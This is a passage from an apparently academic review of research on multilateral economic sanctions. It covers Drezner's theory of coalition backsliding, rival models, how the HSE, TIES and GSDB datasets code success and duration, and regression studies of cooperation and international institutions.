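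This ranking depends on what the primary sender does after its partners leave. If it carried on alone for the remaining eight years, the target would lose another 32, or 52 in all, and would do better to yield at the start. An ad hoc coalition is worse than no coalition only if its collapse leads the primary sender to give up too. Drezner argues that this often happens, because a government would rather back down than stay isolated in a futile policy. He points out that the United States also gave up the grain embargo. But Reagan had promised during his campaign to lift it, so it is hard to know how much the other exporters' defections mattered.

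### What an organisation adds

Drezner doubts that a coalition can credibly threaten to punish members that leave, because its incentives change once a member has gone. Suppose five governments have given up their trade with the target and a sixth resumes its own. If the five sanctioned the sixth, they would lose a second trading partner, so they would rather not punish it, and the sixth knows this. Drezner concludes that only inducements can keep a wavering member in the coalition.

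Martin's theory gives threats a larger role, since a large enough audience cost would make the punishment worth carrying out. The disagreement is about how much a government would suffer for letting a partner go unpunished, which is hard to observe because a successful threat never has to be carried out.

Drezner argues that an international organisation can supply three things to prevent backsliding, including side payments and reassurance. Side payments, such as those made to Jordan, Turkey and other states bordering Iraq, go to members that might otherwise leave. Regular meetings reassure each government that the others remain committed, which matters if its main reason for leaving is the fear that they are about to leave.

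The organisation also gives leaders cover against domestic pressure. During the dispute over North Korea's nuclear programme in 1993 and 1994, Japan was reluctant to impose sanctions without UN backing, partly because its political parties had potentially embarrassing financial links with Chosensoren, an association of Korean residents in Japan. Jennifer Lind, whom Drezner cites, judged that confronting the association would do Japanese leaders far less political damage at home than offending the UN. A UN mandate would therefore have made sanctions easier to defend.

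A government also has more to lose by abandoning sanctions when an organisation it belongs to has mandated them. Leaving an ad hoc coalition damages only that set of sanctions, while defying a mandate also weakens the organisation, which the government may need for other purposes. This could explain why thresholds fall in the six-state example, but it should work only on states that value the organisation.

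A coalition's size may also affect how well its members cooperate. Cato Unbound's *Explaining Which International Organizations Can Best Contribute to the Success* (2014) builds on Drezner's theory and predicts that smaller organisations such as the European Union will be better than the UN at securing their members' cooperation. This fits Drezner's point that in a larger coalition cheating is harder to monitor and each member counts for less.

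Drezner describes enforcement in two ways that are difficult to reconcile. He compares it to the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does best by defecting while the others cooperate. On this view, a state is more tempted to leave as the coalition grows, because it can charge the target more when few others will sell to it. But he also describes defection as contagious, which implies that a state is most willing to stay when everyone else does.

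Which description is right determines what an organisation has to provide. Reassurance is enough for a state that fears being left alone. But a state in a prisoners' dilemma has more reason to sell once it learns that the others are standing firm, and only a side payment or a reluctance to damage the organisation could keep it in the coalition. The same government may respond to both reassurance and the temptation to sell. According to Drezner, Argentina joined the grain exporters' pledge because it believed the others wanted to restrict sales, but soon left for a higher price.

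An organisation may also change the form of decay without stopping it. If leaving is hard, discontented members may stay but let enforcement lapse, as COCOM's members could. Monitoring may help, and Drezner notes that weak states will accept intrusive checks from an organisation even when they would see the same checks by another state as a violation of sovereignty. *International Institutions and Economic Sanctions* argues more cautiously that how far institutions promote cooperation is likely to depend on other conditions.

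Even a coalition that holds together won't win early concessions unless the target expects it to hold. Drezner illustrates the strength of organised coalitions with NATO's 1999 bombing of Serbia, during which the alliance held together for about three months despite domestic pressure in Greece and Italy to withdraw. A senior Yugoslav official said afterwards that his government would have given in sooner if it had not convinced itself that NATO would split.

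### Three rival accounts

Drezner's backsliding members want the same thing from the target but stop being willing to bear the burden of sanctions. *Multilateral Sanctions and Foreign Policy Success* (Miers and Morgan 2002) uses a spatial model, which allows members to want different things. Each possible settlement is a point in a space with one dimension for each issue, and each government prefers settlements closer to its favourite point. If there is only one issue, and all the senders want the target to move in the same direction, a modest concession pleases them all. With several issues, a concession may please one sender and do nothing for another. Miers and Morgan conclude that multilateral sanctions will generally fail more often than unilateral ones.

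Suppose, for example, that two senders can each inflict losses of 30 on a target. One wants it to close a missile factory, a loss of 25 for the target, and the other wants it to free political prisoners, a loss of 40. The first sender would succeed alone. Together, the senders can inflict losses of 60, but meeting both demands would mean a loss of 65, so the target refuses to meet both. It loses least, 55 in total, by closing the factory and enduring the other sender's sanctions. The coalition then splits, although neither sender has lost any resolve. Had both demanded only the prisoners' release, they would have won it, which neither could have done alone. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan 2009) later tested explanations of this kind on the TIES data.

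*Unilateral Versus Multilateral International Sanctions* (Kaempfer and Lowenberg, 1999) argues that a target's policy depends on competition among its domestic interest groups, and that multilateral sanctions may weaken the government's opponents or strengthen supporters of the policy that the senders object to. The paper accepts that multilateral sanctions can be expected to do more economic damage than unilateral ones. But it disagrees with the traditional view, which *Sanctioning South Africa* calls the "damage hypothesis", that the most damaging sanctions have the best chance of changing policy.

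One cause is sanctions rents, the extra profits that people in the target country make when sanctions cause scarcity. Suppose a country imports 100 barrels of oil a day and sells them at cost. A leaky embargo reduces imports to 60 barrels, which smugglers buy and bring in for $15 each and sell for $25. Whoever controls the smuggling makes $600 a day, and if that is a friend of the regime, the embargo is financing the people it was supposed to hurt. The rents exist because the coalition restricts trade without stopping it, since a perfect embargo would leave no oil to sell and without an embargo there would be no scarcity. In Drezner's theory, by contrast, a leak matters mainly because it reduces the pressure on the target and encourages members to leave.

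Kaempfer and Lowenberg also argue that unilateral sanctions often succeed when the sender has close ties to the target. Drezner makes a similar prediction about allies, but he derives it from expectations of conflict rather than from interest groups.

A government may also be unwilling to enforce its own sanctions law. *When Are Sanctions Effective?* (Bapat and Kwon 2014) models a government that can impose sanctions and then decide how strictly to enforce them on its own firms. Strict enforcement may make those firms less competitive, since foreign rivals can take their customers. In the model, sanctions are most likely to succeed when the government's firms have a moderate share of the target country's market.

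To see why, suppose that a target will yield if it loses at least 30 per cent of its supply of some machine, and that no government will enforce a ban if its firms supply more than 60 per cent of that market. A sender whose firms supply 10 per cent can't do enough harm to make the target yield. If its firms supply 80 per cent, a ban would do enough harm, but the sender has too much to lose and lets them keep selling. Only a sender with a share between 30 and 60 per cent can make the target yield with a ban it is willing to enforce. Bapat and Kwon's model also implies that senders are likely to impose sanctions only when the conditions for success are poor, which is another version of the selection effect.

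The same reasoning suggests that lax enforcement can spread for commercial reasons. A government can more easily defend enforcing a ban at home when rival suppliers' governments enforce it too, because its firms still lose sales but their competitors don't gain them. If one government quietly stops checking, firms elsewhere will notice that their rivals are still selling and will press for the same treatment. Enforcement could then break down across the whole coalition even if no member leaves.

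### Where the predictions differ

Each of these theories can explain why cooperation and success did not go together in the early data, so we can't tell from that pattern which theory is right. But they have different implications for how a coalition will fail and what would help it.

| Theory | How the coalition fails | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Drezner | Members lift their sanctions openly, and one departure leads to others | Backing from an organisation that members value |
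| Miers and Morgan | Members disagree about which concessions to accept | Fewer separate demands |
| Kaempfer and Lowenberg | Sanctions strengthen the regime or weaken its opponents, even if no member leaves | Pressure that falls on the regime's supporters |
| Bapat and Kwon | Governments keep the law but let their firms trade | Firms with a moderate share of the target's market |

Some of the predictions conflict. If a new member with an extra demand joins a coalition backed by an organisation, Drezner's theory implies that the added pressure should help, while the spatial model implies that the extra demand may make the whole effort fail. Drezner also expects greater economic costs to bring larger concessions if the coalition holds, whereas Kaempfer and Lowenberg think that those costs may entrench the regime. A coalition that loses no members over ten years looks durable by Drezner's standard,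 but in Bapat and Kwon's model its governments may have stopped enforcing the ban years earlier.

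## How datasets record success, duration and participation

To test these theories, researchers need records of who took part in many sanctions episodes, how long the sanctions lasted and what the target conceded. They build these records by reading the history of each episode and coding it, which means choosing values for it from a fixed list. The coding rules determine which disputes count as sanctions, which endings count as successes and whether a coalition's decay appears in the data.

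### HSE's success score

Most of the early findings about cooperation come from HSE, which grew from 103 cases in 1985 to 116 in 1990. *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007) enlarged it to 174 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. Some cases involve several targets, goals or phases, so most of the statistics use 204 observations.

The HSE dataset includes only sanctions with a foreign policy goal, and leaves out ordinary trade and tax negotiations. It also leaves out most export controls meant only to keep weapons and dangerous materials from a target. COCOM is in the dataset because the United States and some of its allies also wanted to weaken the Soviet economy. An embargo on advanced computer chips that aimed only to keep them from another state would probably fall outside HSE, so HSE's success rate is a poor predictor of whether such an embargo would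 work.

Each observation gets two marks from 1 to 4, one for the policy result and one for the sanctions' contribution to it. The policy mark ranges from 1 if the sender failed to 4 if it largely or entirely achieved its goals. The contribution mark is 1 if sanctions made things worse, 2 if they did little or nothing, 3 if they helped substantially and 4 if they were decisive. The success score is the product of the two marks, and a score of at least 9 out of 16 counts as a success. Both marks must therefore be at least 3, since 4 × 2 is only 8. By this measure, sanctions succeed about a third of the time.

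The contribution score can decide whether sanctions count as a success. HSE gives two separate sets of sanctions on South Africa a policy result of 4 for the end of apartheid. The UN sanctions of 1962 to 1994 score 2 for contribution and count as a failure, while the American and Commonwealth sanctions that began in 1985 score 3 and count as a success. At least 19 of the 204 observations score exactly 8 overall, so lowering the threshold by one point would raise the success rate by at least nine percentage points.

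The compilers admit that these marks involve a good deal of judgement, and they try to limit their own bias by drawing on other scholars' conclusions about each case. One of them explains in an essay for Cato Unbound that the threshold was never meant to represent total victory, which is rare in diplomacy.

### Pape's recount

The National Academies' *International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) points out that both sides in the debate over sanctions cited HSE's success rate of 34 per cent. Optimists thought the rate was higher than sceptics had led people to expect, while sceptics doubted that it was valid.

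The second edition of HSE counted 40 of its 115 cases as successes. Pape (1997) re-examined those 40 in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*. He accepted a success only if the target conceded a significant part of the demand after the sender had threatened or imposed sanctions, and no other explanation was more credible. Only five cases met this standard. He argued that force had decided the outcome in 18 of the others, that the targets in eight had made no meaningful concessions, that six were trade disputes, and that three were impossible to judge.

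Some of Pape's corrections are hard to dispute. Indian troops conquered the princely state of Hyderabad in four days in 1948. Biafra, which had tried to secede from Nigeria, fought for two and a half years until Nigerian troops overran its last strongholds. The Rhodesian case is less clear. Pape writes that sanctions did little damage there for ten years, and that the government sought terms only after guerrillas gained bases in Mozambique and more Soviet and Chinese aid.

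Kimberly Ann Elliott, one of HSE's compilers, replied to Pape in the same journal in 1998 with "The Sanctions Glass: Half Full or Completely Empty?" The compilers kept their method, and the 2007 edition can count sanctions as a success even if they did not determine the outcome. Of the 18 cases that Pape attributed to force, 17 still count as successes. Only Hyderabad, with a score of 8, has dropped below the threshold.

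Pape and the compilers are largely answering different questions. Pape asks whether sanctions can achieve political goals without force, and Biafra is no evidence that they can. The compilers ask whether sanctions helped. That is a reasonable question about Rhodesia, but answering it requires separating the effect of sanctions from the effect of the war, and scholars can easily disagree about that.

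Pape's figure of five successes in 115 cases, or about 4 per cent, is probably too low. He looked for mistakes only among the cases originally coded as successes, so his recount could only reduce the rate. If six of those were really trade disputes, he should also have removed them from the total, along with any trade disputes among the 75 failures.

The disagreement also affects the study of durability, because in HSE a coalition that held together until its target lost a war can look the same as one that held together until its target gave in.

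### Threats and outcomes in TIES

TIES covers far more disputes. *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) describes 1,412 cases, which the research team found by searching news archives and newspaper indexes. Senders imposed sanctions in 845 cases and only threatened them in the other 567. Nearly half the cases, 672, are purely trade disputes, which HSE's compilers try to leave out.

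A case starts on the day a sender threatens or imposes sanctions, or on the day the target breaks a law that provides for them. It ends when the target satisfies the sender, when the sender lifts its sanctions, or when the sender clearly decides not to carry out its threat. Many threats are dropped without an announcement, so coders close a case if they find no mention of sanctions for a year after the last news report about the threat. If the last report appeared on 15 April 2001, the case would end on 15 April 2002, and a new threat in May 2002 would start a new case. This rule counts even a quickly forgotten threat as lasting a year, and it can split one long dispute into several short cases.

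TIES has eleven outcome codes. Five apply to threats and the same five to imposed sanctions: partial acquiescence by the target, complete acquiescence by the target, a negotiated settlement, a stalemate, and capitulation by the sender. The eleventh is "unknown". Acquiescence means the target met some or all of the demand, and capitulation means the sender gave up without getting what it demanded. These codes are more useful than HSE's score for studying decay because they distinguish capitulation from stalemate.

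Of the 1,412 cases, 388 have no known outcome, either because they were still going on or because coders could not find out how they ended. The success rate also depends on whether a researcher counts these cases as failures or leaves them out.

| What counts as success | Successes | Rate if missing outcomes count as failures | Rate without missing outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target acquiesced, partly or completely | 384 | 27.2% | 37.5% |
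| The target acquiesced or the two sides negotiated a settlement | 576 | 40.8% | 56.3% |
| Coders judged that the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32.2% | 44% |

The same data can therefore put the success rate anywhere from just over one in four to more than half. Counting missing outcomes as failures may understate success, since some of these disputes may have ended well for the sender or may still do so. Leaving those disputes out assumes that they would have turned out much like the rest. If all of them had ended in acquiescence, the success rate under the strictest definition would be 55 per cent.

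Negotiated settlements are hard to classify because the sender has usually conceded something too. A government that is tired of its sanctions may accept a weak settlement to avoid appearing to back down, and the broader definition would count that as a success. The last row of the table is based on coders' ratings, from 0 to 10, of how well each side did. Morgan and colleagues warn that coders often disagreed about the scores, although they generally agreed about which side had done better.

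Contrary to the older pattern in HSE, 51 per cent of the 335 multilateral cases with a known outcome succeeded, compared with 31 per cent of the 689 unilateral ones. This raw comparison mixes threats with imposed sanctions and trade disputes with political ones, so it can't show that having partners caused the difference.

### Why the average durations differ

The mean case in TIES lasts 2.43 years, while the mean episode in HSE lasts 6.4. Morgan and colleagues think the gap exists because TIES includes threats, economic disputes and many little-known cases. HSE has only 11 observations in which the sender threatened sanctions but did not impose them.

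Suppose a government maintains one embargo for 20 years and settles four trade disputes with threats lasting three months each. The mean duration is 20 years if a dataset covers only the embargo and 4.2 years if it covers all five cases.

The two datasets also measure duration differently. HSE's compilers subtract the year an episode began from the year it ended and ignore the months. An episode that ran from January 1981 to November 1983 counts as two years, although it lasted 34 months, and one that lasted a few weeks normally counts as a full year. TIES records the day each case began and the day it ended.

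The TIES mean is too low because it leaves out every case without an end date, including some of the longest. For unfinished cases, HSE lists the length so far, which for the Arab League's boycott of Israel was more than 60 years by 2007. Such cases raise any average that includes them, although their final length is not yet known.

HSE's average is probably a better estimate for governments planning a long political embargo, because nearly half of all TIES cases ended within a year and many of them were threats or trade disputes.

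### Newer collections

The Global Sanctions Data Base (GSDB) is the largest of the newer datasets. It began in 2020 with 729 cases and grew to 1,101 a year later. Syropoulos, Felbermayr and colleagues (2022) present the third release in *The Global Sanctions Data Base*, with 1,325 cases from 1950 to May 2022. The compilers record the type of each sanction, the sender's stated objectives, and whether each objective ended in total success, partial success, a negotiated settlement or failure, or was still open. They caution that governments may disguise their real aims.

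The third release also adds a variable for whether sanctions were unilateral or multilateral. This makes it easy to compare coalitions with lone senders, but the variable has only two values, so it doesn't record how many members a coalition had or whether it was shrinking.

A "case" in GSDB can be much smaller than a case in HSE. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the compilers added 99 cases of sanctions on Russia in under three months. They later merged measures with the same sender, target and year, because GSDB records time only in years. One coalition's campaign can still appear as many cases, so GSDB's larger total does not mean it covers more disputes.

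The EUSANCT dataset covers 326 cases between 1989 and 2015 in which the European Union, the UN or the United States, alone or together, threatened or imposed sanctions (Weber and Schneider, 2020, *Codebook EUSANCT Case level Dataset*). Weber and Schneider started from the TIES codebook and merged and updated HSE, TIES and a collection from the GIGA research institute in Hamburg, so EUSANCT is not a fully independent check on the older datasets.

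*The Termination of International Sanctions* (Attia, Grauvogel and von Soest, 2020) examines how sanctions end, covering both target compliance and sender capitulation. The International Sanctions Termination (IST) dataset followed in 2023 and covers EU, UN, US and regional sanctions from 1990 to 2018. It adds variables on the design of sanctions, so that researchers can test whether design affects how sanctions end.

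### The grain embargo in three datasets

The grain embargo against the Soviet Union is a good test of the datasets because its coalition began to decay within days. Carter announced it in January 1980 and Reagan lifted it in April 1981. EUSANCT and IST start too late to include it. The table below gives HSE's entry and the values that the published rules of TIES and GSDB imply.

| | HSE | TIES, by its rules | GSDB, by its rules |
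|---|---|---|---|
| Participation | 3 out of 4 for cooperation, with the European Community as a supporting organisation | The United States as primary sender, with room for four partners | Unilateral or multilateral |
| Length | 1 year | Nearly 16 months, with exact dates | 1980 and 1981 |
| Outcome | 2 out of 16 | Capitulation by the sender after imposing sanctions | Failure |

HSE records the embargo twice, once as an attempt to disrupt a military adventure and once as an attempt to weaken Soviet military power. Both entries have the same values, so one embargo counts as two failures in the statistics.

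HSE rates cooperation on a scale from 1 to 4. A 1 means no cooperation, and a 2 means verbal support and perhaps token restrictions. A 3 means that some of the target's important trading partners imposed meaningful restrictions, limited in time and coverage, and a 4 means a major coordinated effort. A 3 describes the embargo fairly, but it would fit equally well if Argentina, Australia and Canada had all upheld it for a year and then stopped together. The score does not record the order of events, which theories of contagion and backsliding try to explain.

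TIES allows more detail about who took part, because coders can name up to five senders. But its published list of variables has no dates for individual senders, so coders can't show that Argentina left before the case closed in April 1981. If they list Argentina, it appears to have been a sender until then, and if they leave it out, the coalition appears never to have lost it.

GSDB would probably show a failed partial restriction on exports. Even if its compilers gave every exporter a separate entry, they would struggle to record Argentina's change of mind, which took days, because GSDB's smallest unit of time is a year. Canada and Australia would be even harder to record because they gradually sold more grain rather than leaving at a particular moment.

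### What one value per episode hides

HSE's cooperation score has the same problem in much longer episodes. Hufbauer and colleagues use the early years of COCOM to illustrate a score of 4, but they give that one score to all 46 years of the case, from 1948 to 1994. They also give a 4 to the 12 years of sanctions meant to keep Iraq militarily weak after the Gulf War, although they mention that President Clinton had difficulty keeping those sanctions strict. In both cases, as in the grain embargo, the score fits the initial commitment better than what came later.

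The compilers did not always score a coalition's start, however. They use the early phases of the American sanctions on Cuba as an example of a 3, but score the first 29 years as a whole as a 2. The later loss of support seems to have lowered the score for the entire period. A researcher who sees only the number can't tell whether it describes a coalition's start or something like its average.

HSE occasionally shows cooperation falling, because the compilers split some long cases into phases. American sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear programme score 3 for cooperation in a three-year phase and 1 in a later 18-year phase. But the compilers start a new phase mainly when the sender's goals or the circumstances change, and a partner's departure is not enough by itself.

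HSE's cooperation score can hide differences in scope as well as time. The League's sanctions on Italy score a 4, the same as the Allied effort in each world war, even though they never covered oil. The top score requires a coordinated effort by important trading nations, but the sanctions don't have to cover every good.

These gaps alone could produce the puzzle about cooperation. Suppose six broad coalitions form. Three hold together, and two of those succeed. The other three fall apart within a year, and none of them succeeds. A dataset that records only the initial commitment will show two successes in six, a rate of one third. If lone senders also succeed a third of the time, cooperation will seem to make no difference, even though the coalitions that held together succeeded twice as often as lone senders.

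Coding errors can also make cooperation look more helpful than it was. Coders know how an episode ended, and they may rate a coalition's cooperation lower because the coalition failed.

A better record would have one entry for each member in each year, which neither HSE nor TIES has. Dyadic datasets come closest, with a separate entry for each pair of sender and target. GSDB has a dyadic version, and *Codebook EUSANCT Dyadic Dataset* (Weber and Schneider, 2020) describes one for EUSANCT. A dyadic file can show a member leaving only if coders give that member its own end date. If they copy the dates of the whole case to every member, the coalition will appear to end all at once.

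Even accurate dates would capture only the legal side of decay. HSE treats evasion and covert trade as part of every episode, so it doesn't count either as assistance to the target. TIES records which branch of government imposed the sanctions, but not how strictly the government enforced them. Both datasets would still list a country as a full member of the coalition after its customs officers had stopped checking cargoes.

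Researchers can look for lapses in enforcement by comparing a member's legal status with its trade. Syropoulos and colleagues did this for the sanctions imposed after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014. They estimate that the sanctions reduced Russia's trade with the sanctioning countries by 21 per cent on average, but the effects varied widely, even though each country was formally a sender. Canada's trade with Russia fell significantly, the American estimate was negative but not statistically significant, and the estimate for Japan was positive. These differences don't prove that some governments were lax, because the sanctions were only partial and each country traded different goods.

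## Regression studies of cooperation and international institutions

HSE and TIES rarely record a coalition losing members, but researchers can use them to test whether broad coalitions are more successful than lone senders and whether backing from an international organisation makes a difference. They have mostly done this with regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with one factor while holding other measured factors constant.

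### What predicts cooperation

Lisa Martin analysed 99 cases in 1992 to explain how many states join in sanctions, not whether the target gives in. Her main finding, in Walentek's summary, was that international organisations are crucial to coordinating sanctions. Drezner notes that large demands and expectations of future conflict did not predict cooperation in Martin's tests.

Martin measures participation, so a coalition that broke up within a month can score as high as one that lasted ten years. The order of events is also uncertain. Martin assumed that an organisation gives its support before governments decide whether to cooperate, but Drezner describes a primary sender lobbying foreign governments and their representatives in the organisation at the same time. If governments usually agree on sanctions first and then ask for a mandate, the mandate may be a result of cooperation rather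 than its cause.

Drezner ran similar tests on HSE to see whether governments seek partners mainly for their hardest disputes. In 115 observations, neither a territorial dispute nor a hostile relationship between sender and target predicted significantly more cooperation. He also found no significant link between a sender's appeal to sovereignty and organisations' support for sanctions. He therefore doubts that tough bargaining explains the poor record of coalitions, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

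Help for the target from a third government did predict both cooperation and an organisation's support. Senders may look for partners when the target has a patron, or a patron may step in because a coalition has formed. Either way, coalitions in HSE were more likely than lone senders to face a target with outside help.

### Drezner's interaction term

Drezner's main test uses 110 HSE observations and two outcome variables. The first, sanctions success, is HSE's score from 1 to 4 for the policy result. The second, concession size, runs from 0 to 4 and also reflects how much the sender asked for. A target that fully meets a minor demand scores 3, the same as one that makes major concessions to a major demand.

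The four-point cooperation score comes from HSE. Drezner used HSE's case histories to add a variable for institutional support, which equals 1 if an international organisation called for or enforced the sanctions and 0 otherwise. Only 24 episodes had this support.

A simple regression would estimate a single effect of cooperation across all coalitions. If cooperation helps when an organisation backs it and hurts when none does, the two effects could cancel out and make cooperation seem not to matter. To separate them, Drezner adds an interaction term, the cooperation score multiplied by the support variable. This term equals the cooperation score in episodes with an organisation and 0 in all others. Its coefficient measures how much the effect of cooperation changes when an organisation is involved.

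| | Effect on concession size | Effect on sanctions success |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation | −0.594 (*t* = −2.78) | −0.557 (*t* = −2.62) |
| Institutional support | −1.396 (*t* = −1.17) | −1.280 (*t* = −1.05) |
| Cooperation × institutional support | 0.915 (*t* = 2.18) | 0.779 (*t* = 1.85) |

The *t*-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, which measures the estimate's uncertainty. By convention, a value above about 2 or below about −2 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a value that extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. The interaction is significant for concession size but narrowly misses the threshold for sanctions success, where the probability is 6.5 per cent.

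Without an organisation, each step up the cooperation scale lowers the model's prediction of concession size by 0.594. With an organisation, each step raises it by 0.321 (−0.594 + 0.915). More cooperation therefore goes with smaller concessions in ad hoc coalitions and larger ones in coalitions backed by an organisation.

These numbers come from Drezner's ordered probit model, which places outcomes on an abstract scale, so they are not percentages. We can convert them if we assume that a lone sender without an organisation has a 50 per cent chance of winning at least a moderate concession. Holding everything else in the model constant, Drezner's three coefficients for concession size then give the following chances for other senders.

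| Level of cooperation | Without an organisation | With an organisation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 32% |
| Minor | 28% | 44% |
| Modest | 12% | 56% |
| Significant | 4% | 69% |

These estimates suggest that a sender acting alone would sharply reduce its chances of success if it recruited many partners without getting a mandate from an international organisation, but would improve them if it got both. A mandate without partners would not help.

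The contrast is probably too sharp. Only ten of the 110 observations had significant cooperation, so the bottom row rests on ten episodes and on the assumption that every step up the scale has the same effect. The positive effect under an organisation is also uncertain. Drezner calls it significant, but his *t*-statistic of 2.18 tests the difference between the two kinds of coalition, not the net effect of 0.321. That net effect is the sum of the coefficients for cooperation and the interaction, whose standard errors, as implied by his table, are about 0.21 and 0.42. The standard error of the sum must be at least the difference between these, about 0.21, so the *t*-statistic for the net effect is at most about 1.56, below the conventional threshold.

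Drezner has good evidence that cooperation has a different effect when an organisation is involved, but weaker evidence that adding members to a coalition that an organisation supports wins larger concessions.

Drezner's model also holds the target's economic losses constant, so in effect it compares coalitions with lone senders that did equal damage. Yet inflicting larger losses is one of the main reasons to seek partners. He also estimated how cooperation affects those losses, which allows a rough correction. Each step of ad hoc cooperation cost the target another 0.735 per cent of its gross national product, and each additional 1 per cent lost raised the prediction for concession size by 0.206. Multiplying the two gives about 0.15, so counting the extra damage would change the effect of ad hoc cooperation from −0.594 to about −0.44, which is smaller but still negative.

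### Losses to the target

The same data on losses can help test why ad hoc coalitions might fail. If smugglers and dishonest members were undoing the sanctions, a broader ad hoc coalition should cause no larger losses than a lone sender. With an organisation monitoring trade, losses should increase with cooperation.

In a regression with other variables held constant, Drezner found that cooperation among senders increased the target's losses by a statistically significant amount, and that an organisation's support made no statistically significant difference to that effect. Without an organisation, sanctions cost the target 1.04 per cent of its gross national product when a sender acted alone and 3.27 per cent when cooperation was significant. With an organisation and significant cooperation, the figure was 3.73 per cent, and Drezner attributes part of the difference to the organisation cutting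 off its own aid. Losses did not rise with every increase in cooperation, as ad hoc coalitions with modest cooperation inflicted losses of only 1.00 per cent.

HSE's estimates may cover only the declared cost of sanctions and overstate losses by missing covert trade. Drezner checked this by analysing ad hoc coalitions separately. If HSE had overstated the losses in those cases, the recorded losses should have predicted concessions poorly. They predicted concessions slightly better than in the other cases, so a large error of this kind is less likely, though the estimate for any particular embargo could still be wrong.

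Drezner finds little support for tough bargaining or sanctions busting as explanations for why ad hoc coalitions fail, so he concludes by elimination that they fail because governments backslide and targets expect them to. None of his variables records whether or when a member left, or whether the target believed the coalition would collapse.

### The reversal in TIES

Bapat and Morgan found a different result for coalitions in general when they analysed the first version of the larger TIES dataset, which contains 888 cases of threatened and imposed sanctions from 1971 to 2000. In their analysis, multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. Of the theories they tested, their results supported the spatial model, in which the effect of having partners depends on how many issues are at stake and whether an institution is involved.

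According to Walentek, multilateral sanctions worked best when the senders pursued a single issue or when they pursued several issues through an international organisation. Their advantage over unilateral sanctions was greatest in security disputes.

Bapat and Morgan's results conflict with Drezner's most clearly for an ad hoc coalition with a single demand. Drezner's estimates imply that such a coalition will do worse than a lone sender, while Bapat and Morgan's imply that it will do better. Both sets of estimates imply that a coalition with several demands needs an organisation.

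Walentek also identifies a weakness in the evidence for the spatial model. Few of the multilateral cases involved several issues, so coding errors could account for the low success rate of those that did. If there were 20 such cases, for example, reclassifying four would change the rate by 20 percentage points.

Sanctions with partners also had a higher raw success rate in the 2014 update of TIES, 51 per cent compared with 31 per cent for sanctions without partners. With more than a thousand known outcomes, a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Still, Morgan and colleagues describe the evidence as suggestive. Multilateral sanctions, sanctions through institutions and successful sanctions all became more common after the Cold War. Better relations among the great powers could have made coalitions easier to form and also left targets with fewer protectors, in which case coalitions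 might explain only part of the gap.

Another difficulty is that TIES opens a separate case for each target. Between 2000 and 2005, the United States threatened many members of the International Criminal Court to get Americans exempted from prosecution, and this campaign produced 71 cases. If all of them count as unilateral and have known outcomes, they make up about a tenth of the 689 unilateral cases behind the 31 per cent figure. An ordinary significance test would treat them as 71 independent disputes, even though they come from a single American policy.

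### Testing every combination of variables

Earlier studies disagree about whether coalitions make sanctions more successful. *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness* (Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues, 2013) lists two studies that found multilateral sanctions more successful, one that found no significant difference, and one, by Drezner, that found them less successful. It also lists two studies on international organisations, one with a positive result and one with a null result.

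A regression result can depend on which other variables the researcher includes. Suppose that coalitions usually act through organisations and that only the organisation helps. A regression without a variable for organisations will show that coalitions help, but this effect may disappear when the researcher adds that variable. Since nobody knows the correct list of variables, researchers can reach different answers with equally reasonable models.

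Bapat and colleagues therefore tested every combination of 18 factors that earlier scholars had proposed, such as the target's losses, the presence of an alliance, the number of senders and the involvement of an organisation. This gives 2<sup>18</sup> − 1 = 262,143 possible models, and each factor appears in 131,072 of them. They ran all the models on three sets of cases from the first version of TIES: 842 cases of threats and imposed sanctions together, 510 cases of imposed sanctions, and 664 cases that included a threat. They counted a case as a success if the target gave in wholly or partly, or if the two sides negotiated a settlement.

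Only two factors, the involvement of an international institution and a major or severe cost to the target, had a robust positive link with success in all three analyses. Having more than one sender showed no systematic effect, although it could look important in some models. This suggests that the gap in raw success rates between multilateral and unilateral sanctions may come largely from other features of multilateral cases, including the organisations that often take part in them.

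Bapat and colleagues' result for threats is especially useful because a study of imposed sanctions alone can miss an organisation's influence on targets that yield earlier. Suppose organisations and lone senders each threaten 100 targets. Sixty targets yield to the organisations' threats, and ten of the remaining 40 yield once sanctions begin. Only 20 yield to the lone senders' threats, and 20 of the remaining 80 yield once sanctions begin. A study of imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 25 per cent for both, although organisations won 70 disputes and lone senders only 40. Bapat and colleagues found a positive link at both stages, so the loss of targets that yield to threats can't easily explain their result.

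Even so, running more regressions doesn't establish causation. If something outside the list of 18 factors affects both institutional involvement and success, all 262,143 models will have the same bias. Bapat and colleagues used a lenient significance threshold of 10 per cent rather than 5, and they say that they did not try to establish causes or model how threats lead to sanctions. They also left out interactions between factors, so their null result for the number of senders is compatible with Drezner's theory, in which coalitions help in some conditions and hurt in others, and the average effect could be close to zero.

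The measure of institutional involvement is also broad. In the later version of TIES, an organisation coordinated the sanctions in 353 of the 1,325 cases with a clear primary sender, but only 285 of these 1,325 cases were multilateral. At least 68 cases therefore involved an organisation but only one recorded sender. Institutionalised cooperation requires several governments to act together, so a robust effect of institutional involvement is not quite the same as an effect of such cooperation.

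A yes-or-no variable also doesn't show which organisations help, so it can't be used to test the prediction that smaller ones hold their members together better. The 2014 update of TIES makes this easier to test because it identifies the organisation involved if it is one of the 17 that take part most often.

In Drezner's regressions, friendlier relations between sender and target went with larger concessions, as his theory of conflict expectations predicts. The sensitivity analysis by Bapat and colleagues also weakens the case for this claim, since it found no systematic effect of a formal alliance. They cite research on American sanctions that found allies less likely to concede, including Nooruddin (2002), *Modeling Selection Bias in Studies of Sanctions Efficacy*. A formal alliance is a cruder measure than HSE's rating of a relationship, so the two sets of results are not strictly comparable.

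### Reputation and repeated dealings

Walentek returns to Martin's question of why governments join sanctions. Some scholars think leaders want partners mainly to impress voters at home. Walentek compares this with the view that governments cooperate to make sanctions more effective, and asks how they overcome the temptation to let others bear the cost.

His model treats two senders as players in a prisoners' dilemma. Suppose each gains 50 when the other imposes sanctions and loses 20 by imposing its own. If both impose sanctions, each ends up with 30. A government that trades while its partner imposes sanctions gets 50, so if they play only once, both would keep trading.

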